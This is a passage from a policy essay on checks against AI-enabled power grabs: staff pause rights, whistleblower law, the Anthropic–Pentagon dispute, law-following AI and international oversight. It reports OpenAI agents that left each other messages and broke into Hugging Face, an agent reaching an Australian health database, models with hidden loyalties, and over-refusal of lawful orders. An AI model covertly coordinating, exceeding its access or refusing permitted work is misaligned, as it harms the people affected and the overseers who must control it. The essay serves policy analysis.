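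Rivals are another obstacle, because a company with equally good AI could examine a competitor's systems for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues think the pressures towards concentration are stronger than those against it. But they acknowledge that since 2020 more than twenty groups have trained models costing nearly as much as the most expensive ones, compared with four in the two decades before, and that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year.

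The plotter also has to trust the AI. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power can't easily use people to keep that AI under control. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could end up handing the country to a system that nobody controls.

AI systems might refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers do. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups. But robots running the same model will probably all make the same decision, whereas soldiers decide individually. A leader could also give the model false news about an emergency, and it would have less chance than a soldier to find out the truth.

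People have the most influence before AI replaces them, because they have to help build and install the systems that take over their work. A developer could preserve some of that influence by requiring that several people from different teams approve each change to a model's training and keep access to the full records. Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing access to the best models with several independent groups outside the company. They admit a powerful leader might remove these protections, but think the protections can still work by denying the leader an easy opportunity.

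### The right to stop the line

Refusing an order usually takes courage, but Toyota's andon cord made it routine. A worker who notices a fault pulls the cord to call the team leader. If they can't fix the fault before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops.

The rule against punishing anyone who pulls the cord, which Rosenbacke and colleagues stress, gives little protection if managers can find another excuse to dismiss that worker. The business scholar Paul Adler described a stronger protection in *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), his study of a California car factory. General Motors closed the factory in 1982, and it reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota. Most of its first workers had been employed there before. They could now stop the line, and the company promised not to lay anyone off unless its survival was at stake. It kept that promise in 1988,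 when poor sales left the factory running at less than 60 per cent of capacity. By the end of 1986 the factory was more productive than any other General Motors plant. Toyota had also changed the training, the teams and the management, so the cord may explain only a little of that productivity.

At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a button that lets any engineer pause a training run or test. An engineer at OpenAI with doubts could have used it to pause the test behind the Hugging Face break-in on 27 June 2026 without persuading the other staff on call, and a manager would have had to give a reason for restarting the test.

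False alarms would waste little time if restarting were quick. Suppose 1,000 engineers each stop a run by mistake once every two years, and each stop lasts an hour. A company with 50 runs going at all times would lose 500 hours a year, or about 0.1 per cent of its running time. A supervisor should also count how often staff use the button, because a year without any stops probably means people are afraid to press it.

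### Letters and resignations

Staff who can't stop something themselves can warn the public. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

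A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 names. By September the total had passed 1,300, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn figures, that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's.

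Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both their companies endorsed it, so it is weak evidence of whether staff would oppose an employer that disagreed with them. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, while others may have worried about their careers.

Broad support also required vague wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz agrees that it understates the danger but thinks a blunter text would have attracted fewer important signers. The signers also disagreed widely in their own comments. An Anthropic employee wanted binding regulation immediately, while Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many plans for a slowdown would put AI in a few hands.

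Jacob Coxon had signed the letter too. About six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic, and his posts explaining why reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, supported him publicly and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) cites a New York Times report that staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google had been organising in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some urged their executives to pause development.

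Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Three other senators, from both parties, were working on a safety bill. Sources said it was largely a response to Coxon's resignation, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The draft would have let Washington block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Amodei called for a slower pace the same month.

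Coxon probably hastened this response more than he caused it. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a global pause, and the Hugging Face break-in had already alarmed legislators. But Austin notes that President Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down.

Resigning can also weaken supervision. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in 1970 that a dissatisfied member of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Someone who leaves can usually speak more freely, but no longer sees the logs or attends the meetings. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain are less likely to refuse a dangerous order. Marks and Evan Hubinger spoke publicly and stayed, though they work for a chief executive who shares many of their fears.

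### What whistleblower laws protect

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the law offered him little protection. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

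| | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| **US federal law now** | Private-sector staff in particular situations | Specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill)** | AI company employees; a version for the defence bill adds contractors | Violations of law, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, safety or national security |
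| **California's SB 53** | All employees for violations; only some safety staff for other dangers | Violations of SB 53, and catastrophic risks |
| **EU law** | People with a professional link to the developer, including contractors and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act |

Sayidali and colleagues consider the federal bill the best of the American proposals because it would let employees warn the government without first identifying a broken law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote.

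SB 53's protections are much narrower. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that when no law has been broken, only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents can report such a danger, and that it is unclear exactly who counts. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group.

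An engineer with no safety duties who maintains a developer's software store might notice agents leaving each other messages, as they did at OpenAI in May 2026. If the company hasn't clearly broken SB 53, the law may not help an engineer who warns the attorney general and loses the job. A safety researcher in the same position would still have to show reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic. The statute's list of protected recipients, which Counsel Stack reproduces, doesn't include journalists.

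SB 53 gives directors a source of information that managers don't control. Developers must let safety staff report anonymously, give them monthly updates, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, except those a report accuses (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). But urgent reports should go to directors the same day, because a lot can happen in AI within a quarter. OpenAI's agents discovered Hugging Face's passwords only 59 days after leaving their first message.

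In the EU, people can write directly to the supervisor, the AI Office, through an online channel it opened in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can submit documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, so earlier users had to rely on anonymity. That protection will probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco, whose dismissal would fall under American law.

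There is no evidence yet on how much people use these channels. California's attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of reports by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. No European count had appeared by early December 2026.

### Do protection and rewards uncover wrongdoing?

The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find who had exposed each one. Employees exposed about 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the employees who were named, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen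 their duties change significantly.

Financial rewards made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of those in industries where no such rewards were available. By contrast, the share that employees exposed did not rise after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection against retaliation.

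The study could count only frauds that came to light, it covered only two years after the 2002 law, and healthcare differs from other industries in more than its whistleblower rewards. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that protection alone is too weak, since a promise of reinstatement does little for someone who expects the whole industry to stop hiring them.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers whistleblowers a reward, and a share of SB 53's fines would be too small to matter. Thirty per cent of the maximum $1 million penalty is $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. But ten per cent of a $1.5 billion European fine would be $150 million. A reward that large could tempt staff to let a small problem grow before reporting it, so lawmakers should cap the amount and reduce it for anyone who waited.

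Rewards also bring in more reports than a small agency can read. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which has its own reward programme, received about 3,000 tips in 2012 and more than 18,000 in 2023. If the EU's unit of 36 people received 18,000 tips a year, each person would have 500 to assess on top of their other work.

### Why people stay silent

Owning shares in the company can discourage staff from giving a warning even when nobody retaliates. If an engineer owns $3 million of shares and a public warning would lower the share price by 10 per cent, speaking up costs the engineer $300,000. Confidentiality agreements add the threat of a lawsuit. A law can void such agreements when someone warns a regulator, as SB 53 does for the staff and dangers it covers, but it can't remove the engineer's financial interest in the share price.

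Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such uncertainty by itself discourages other staff from speaking up.

Staff may also side with the person they ought to check. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive and then resigned. Employees who admire a founder, or whose shares would lose value if the founder left, may help that founder defeat another guardrail, such as the board.

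Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. An employee who published the full logs of the Hugging Face test could prove that OpenAI had been careless, but would also show criminals how the agents got in. Employees can instead send such evidence to a regulator with secure systems, and the public can learn of a serious warning without learning the method. Employees will accept this arrangement only if the regulator acts, so they should be free to tell the public that they have made a report if, say, 30 days pass without a response.

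The public's attention is harder to keep than its agreement. In a poll Austin cites, 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63 per cent favoured a pause, yet she sees no reliable way for those preferences to affect decisions. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on software to analyse military drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025, when far fewer people were paying attention. A year later, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI again asked their companies to resist military pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A promise that employees win during a protest will last longer if they get it written into a contract or law that the company can't change alone.

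## Limits on governments that hold powerful AI

Writing a company's promise into law helps only if the government obeys the law too. To supervise AI companies, a government needs powers to inspect unreleased models, demand records and order work to stop, and officials can misuse each of them. They could block a model because its maker criticised the president, or take a model they inspected and use it to spy on the opposition.

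James Madison described this difficulty in 1788, while urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. A government must be able to control the people it governs, he wrote in Federalist No. 51, but the constitution must also oblige it "to control itself". He considered elections the main safeguard but also wanted "auxiliary precautions". He proposed dividing power among a legislature, an executive and courts, and giving the officials in each the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who wants the Senate to matter will resist a president who ignores it, even if the senator isn't especially virtuous.

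Political parties weaken this motive. The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that American politicians compete mainly as parties, so Congress does much less to check a president when the president's party controls it. Two branches run by one party tend to share most of their judgements, so the second adds less independent oversight.

### How AI changes each check

Congress can refuse to pay for a programme, but this check weakens as AI makes surveillance cheaper. Suppose monitoring a large city takes 10,000 analysts at $150,000 a year each. Congress would have to approve $1.5 billion a year, and thousands of people would know about the programme. If AI did the same work for $15 million, an agency could probably pay for it from its existing budget.

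Congress also finds it hard to make a president spend money. In *Global Health Council v. Trump*, aid organisations sued the administration for withholding money that Congress had set aside for foreign aid. A divided appeals court held that the organisations could not bring their constitutional claims, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, explains. A president who disliked an AI supervisor might therefore try to withhold its funding.

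Laws that expire force officials to justify a power again. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government used Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden, a government contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so its supporters needed a new vote. Congress renewed the power only after adding a ban on bulk collection. Without the deadline, Congress could have kept the programme by doing nothing. A law that lets agencies search personal data with AI could expire every two years unless the agencies first report how many people's data they searched and what they found.

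Courts limit searches through warrants, which require the police to show a judge why they suspect a particular person. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy location data from brokers. When analysts had to study the data themselves, an agency could look at only a few people. An AI model could combine records of everyone's purchases and movements, and no judge would see a request because the agency would never have to name a suspect. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring a warrant to search combined data, however the agency obtained it.

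A judge who hears only the government's side can miss a lot. The secret court that repeatedly approved the phone records programme also approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications. Inspectors general can read files that outsiders never see, so they are well placed to check what an agency's AI agents have done. But the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

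Madison expected the division between the federal government and the states to provide further security. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order local police to run a federal programme, in that case background checks on gun buyers. A president who needs local police for something unpopular therefore has to persuade thousands of sheriffs and police chiefs. A federal agency with good enough AI might not need their help. States could still withhold some of their own data, such as driving licence photographs.

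Elections come at fixed times, and voters can punish only what they know about. The midterms of November 2026 changed which party will control Congress, but Americans won't choose another president until November 2028. All these checks also work only if people carry out court rulings and obey newly elected governments, a condition that an AI-enabled coup would remove.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

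A dispute in 2026 tested several of these checks. Most of the facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats most of them as undisputed. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but Anthropic's terms forbade using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

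That autumn the department demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen how much surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

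Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

The department justified the designation in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an undersecretary, dated three days after the announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Yet Michael emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, and wrote that "we are very close here".

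Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts then reached opposite conclusions:

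| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | 27 August, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September, for the department by two votes to one |
| **Law the department used** | A military procurement statute on supply-chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Was there a supply-chain risk?** | No; Anthropic can't reach a model after delivery | Yes; the department had ample support for finding one |
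| **Was it retaliation?** | Yes, for criticising the government | No; Anthropic had refused contract terms |

Judge Rita Lin of the district court found that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a delivered model. By then, the department had retreated from its claim about backdoor access and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin also found that Hegseth's letters to Congress did not describe any such measures he had considered. A reporting duty can therefore help a court even if nobody in Congress acts on the report.

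The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), was more willing to defer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted. Both voted for the department, while Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) describes how the majority distinguished refusing terms from speaking out. That distinction is hard to apply here because Michael's memo cited both.

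If both rulings stand, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain but can't enforce the wider ban on contractors. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December.

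### Did a company check the state or override it?

On one reading, Anthropic acted as a check on the government, as Madison hoped rival institutions would. It refused to help with two dangerous uses of state power, made the disagreement public and took it to court. Congress had not settled how far the government may use AI to watch Americans, so without the refusal the department could have decided this alone.

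However, the refusal was a weak check. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see whether the department broke them. The department also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Suppose five companies can each supply a good enough model, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one will agree.

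Hegseth thought Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that the department call it in real time to request exceptions to its limits, which would be a bad arrangement during a missile attack. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic has changed its commitments before. Just Security's essay points out that on 25 February, during the dispute, the company dropped its promise not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safety measures.

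The objection to a corporate veto is a good reason for the department to buy from another company, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. The objection does not justify a ban on Anthropic's unrelated business with contractors. The refusal would be much closer to a veto if Anthropic had the only model good enough for a vital task. That could happen, and Hegseth's threat to compel supply suggests he already considered Claude hard to replace.

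Congress would be better placed to set both limits. A statute could forbid warrantless AI surveillance of Americans and specify when a human must approve a lethal strike. It would bind every supplier, and voters could replace the legislators who wrote it. An inspector general could check compliance better than a company can. For example, the government version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt, and an inspector could read those scores even though Anthropic can't.

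### Who controls the regulator

Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three days later, the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, read the post as a warning against any regulator that answers to the White House. Gadinis therefore objects to a new cabinet agency, an office that could block releases, and an industry body reporting to a Treasury official.

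Congress could once limit presidents' power to dismiss some agency heads. In 1935 the Supreme Court held that a president could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy. The court narrowed that protection in 2020 for agencies with a single head. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, and her case reached the court. According to Gadinis, its June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. If an AI regulator blocked a model made by one of the president's donors, the president could replace the regulator the next day, and the successor could lift the order.

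Protection from dismissal would solve only part of the problem. It keeps officials in office after an unpopular decision, but the president still chooses their successors and Congress usually controls their budget. It also doesn't make them competent or brave. The Federal Reserve's supervisors were independent but still acted too late at Silicon Valley Bank. Independence also makes it harder for voters to remove a captured or incompetent regulator, which is the best argument for presidential control.

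Congress can still make interference more visible. It could require a regulator to publish test results by a fixed date and let courts review the regulator's refusal to act. A president who wanted to hide a bad result would then have to break a law openly, instead of quietly replacing an official. The president also cannot dismiss state regulators, such as California's attorney general, who is elected by that state's voters.

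Gadinis would instead copy the international board that sets accounting standards. It began in 1973 as a club of accountants and, after pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, separated from the profession in 2001. Its members worked full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. An AI board built this way would write the requirements, and separate auditors would check whether each developer met them.

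Politicians can still put pressure on such a board. In March 2009 members of Congress threatened to legislate unless the US accounting board loosened its rules on valuing banks' troubled assets, and the board did so three weeks later. A standards board also can't stop a model unless a law or regulator gives its standards force. Gadinis says the SEC, which pushed the accountants to reform, is now one of the agencies that answer to the president. The White House could therefore still decide whether the standards are enforced, even though his design would prevent it from writing them.

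The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, five days after the White House accord, is a form of supervision run entirely by the president. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. None of them has a vote, and because no statute created the task force, Trump can change its mission or abolish it at any time.

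It also has a conflict of interest. Emil Michael, who is building its system for laboratories to report breaches, wrote the memo against Anthropic. His department buys AI from the companies whose failures he would hear about. Anthropic's staff have some reason to fear that he would use a frank report against them, since he treated criticism in the press as a security risk in the memo. An office that neither buys AI nor negotiates contracts would be a better place to send such reports.

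### AI that refuses unlawful orders

A government could use AI that refuses to take part in abuses, rather than depend on a regulator to catch them afterwards. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue for AI agents that obey the law even when the person in charge orders otherwise, unlike "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes for their users. Armies already have a similar rule. Soldiers must normally obey orders, but being ordered to shoot prisoners is no defence, because any reasonable soldier would know the order was illegal.

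AI models should refuse only in clear cases because they will sometimes refuse lawful orders as well as obey unlawful ones. Suppose an agency gives a model a million orders a year, of which 100 are clearly unlawful. If the model refuses 99 per cent of these and wrongly refuses one lawful order in 1,000, it blocks 99 unlawful orders and about 1,000 lawful ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a harmless version of this problem when the commercial model of Claude refused some of its prompts. When a model refuses an order, the order should therefore go to a second official and an inspector general's log, so that someone can correct a mistake quickly. The log would also expose an official who keeps rewording an unlawful order. If each new wording independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting past the model, an official who tried 100 would have a 63 per cent chance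 of succeeding at least once.

Many orders are not clearly legal or illegal, so someone has to interpret the law. The government's lawyers are a poor choice. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that the CIA could lawfully use waterboarding, and the department withdrew its main memo two years later. A model that deferred to such advice would have helped the CIA use waterboarding in the meantime. But if the model relied on its own interpretation, it would exercise power that nobody had given it. Courts have the best claim to decide, but they are slow, and Anthropic's case shows that judges can disagree about the same conduct. A duty judge could rule on urgent questions within hours, as judges already do for some warrants.

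Who sets the rule is open to the same dispute as Anthropic's contract. If the developer trains the model to refuse, officials can complain that a company is limiting the state. An agency that sets its own rule can also remove it. A legislature could define the refusals in public and have outside testers check them. Since a delivered Claude model doesn't change by itself, the testers could approve one version and inspectors could later confirm that the agency was still running it. But law-following AI would still help with any abuse the law permits, which may include searching data an agency has bought.

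### AI as a fourth power

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, extend Madison's idea beyond the branches of government. They divide society into People, the State, Enterprises and AI, and propose checks and balances among all four. They count an AI system as an actor when others have to treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass them, as when a bank freezes an account because its fraud software raised an alert. They do not claim that AI is conscious or should have legal rights.

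They track five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people can know), narrative, authoritative and physical. This helps show that when the State and an Enterprise argued over surveillance in the Anthropic dispute, the People it would affect were not represented in the negotiations. It also highlights the power an agency gains when its staff can no longer work without a particular model.

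Madison's method is harder to apply to the fourth actor, AI systems. It relies on officials who want to protect their own offices, and a fraud detector has none. An AI system that did want to keep its power would be alarming, and few people would want to use it as a counterweight to the president. Companies and governments also train, own and switch off these systems. If a police department's software recommends arresting the wrong person, calling the software an actor could help the department and the developer avoid blame.

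Some of the four groups are too broad. AI is not a single actor, since models from rival companies may work against each other. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues sort universities and charities into the other groups by who funds them and whom they answer to, so an evaluator that a developer pays might count as part of the Enterprises it is supposed to check. They also limit their proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, because checks and balances require a government that can share power. The scheme is more useful for finding out who has gained power than for deciding who should have it. For that decision, it is safer to treat a government's AI as part of the State and hold a named official responsible for what it does.

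## Supervision across borders

A government official answers to the courts and voters of one country, but the AI models they control can affect people anywhere. Australian voters, for example, have no say in how OpenAI, an American company, supervises its agents. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

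People outside the United States also have no say in how the American government supervises AI companies. After the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide, and customers abroad could not vote out the officials who issued the order. A state that leads in AI could also use its lead to spy on foreigners or coerce their governments, and no institution outside that state could stop it. The European Union can keep a dangerous model off its own market, but that doesn't prevent a company elsewhere from training the model or losing control of it.

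A state that restrains its own developers gains little if other states do nothing. Suppose ten countries host frontier developers, and each country adds an independent 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster that would harm everyone. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year is 9.6 per cent. A country that halves its own risk lowers the total only to 9.1 per cent, yet it bears the full burden of its stricter rules. If all ten halved their risk, the total would fall to 4.9 per cent.

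### What an international body could do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the jobs international bodies could do and matches them to four designs that have precedents. Bengio and Gillian Hadfield are among the co-authors.

| Job | Proposed body | Precedent | Closest thing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared science** | Commission on Frontier AI | The IPCC, which assesses climate science | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
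| **Standards** | Advanced AI Governance Organization | The International Civil Aviation Organization | Joint statements by governments |
| **Inspection** | The same organization | The International Atomic Energy Agency | None |
| **Joint development** | AI Safety Project for research; Frontier AI Collaborative for building and sharing models | The physics laboratory CERN; the vaccine alliance Gavi | None at the frontier |

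Shared science requires the least of governments, because they don't have to act on a report. Inspection requires much more, since a state has to let foreigners examine some of its most valuable technology. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, though they think the rivals could share an interest in safe AI.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*. The Assembly voted to appoint them in February 2026. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts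 to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two Americans, a Russian, an Iranian and an Israeli among the nominees. Members serve for three years and represent only themselves.

The UN does not review or approve the findings of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI panel can therefore work faster, and no government can weaken its text, but governments may find it easier to ignore conclusions they never approved. In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with what AI can do. Its first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, came out two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident. In that brief, the panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance.

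The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI, so it cannot examine how the Pentagon uses Claude. It also cannot recommend particular policies or compel a company to hand over records.

Tucker and colleagues object to the panel choosing an AI agent's break-in as its first case, and complain that the panel is opaque. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed. Few people understand frontier AI without having worked with its developers or funders, so the panel can't avoid every such tie. But it could publish each member's interests and exclude members from briefs on companies they have a stake in. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke thinks the panel can give governments a shared evidence base only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

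### The declarations of 2026

The panel's reports are meant to inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in which every country has a voice. The UN scheduled the forum's first meeting for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. In November the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to use the forum to agree on minimum requirements for frontier AI and to work towards a framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

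Smaller groups of countries have gone further. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory tests before release and asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches dangerous capabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries a day later, and Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) put the number at 26 by 25 September. The United States and China were missing, and none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council was on the first list.

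Two of the five, Britain and France, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments and developers also agreed to publish evaluation results in a common format. These promises are useful, but the declaration names no one outside a company who can order a shutdown and sets no penalty for breaking it. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

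Britain hopes to bring in the absent powers through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its four principles appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026):

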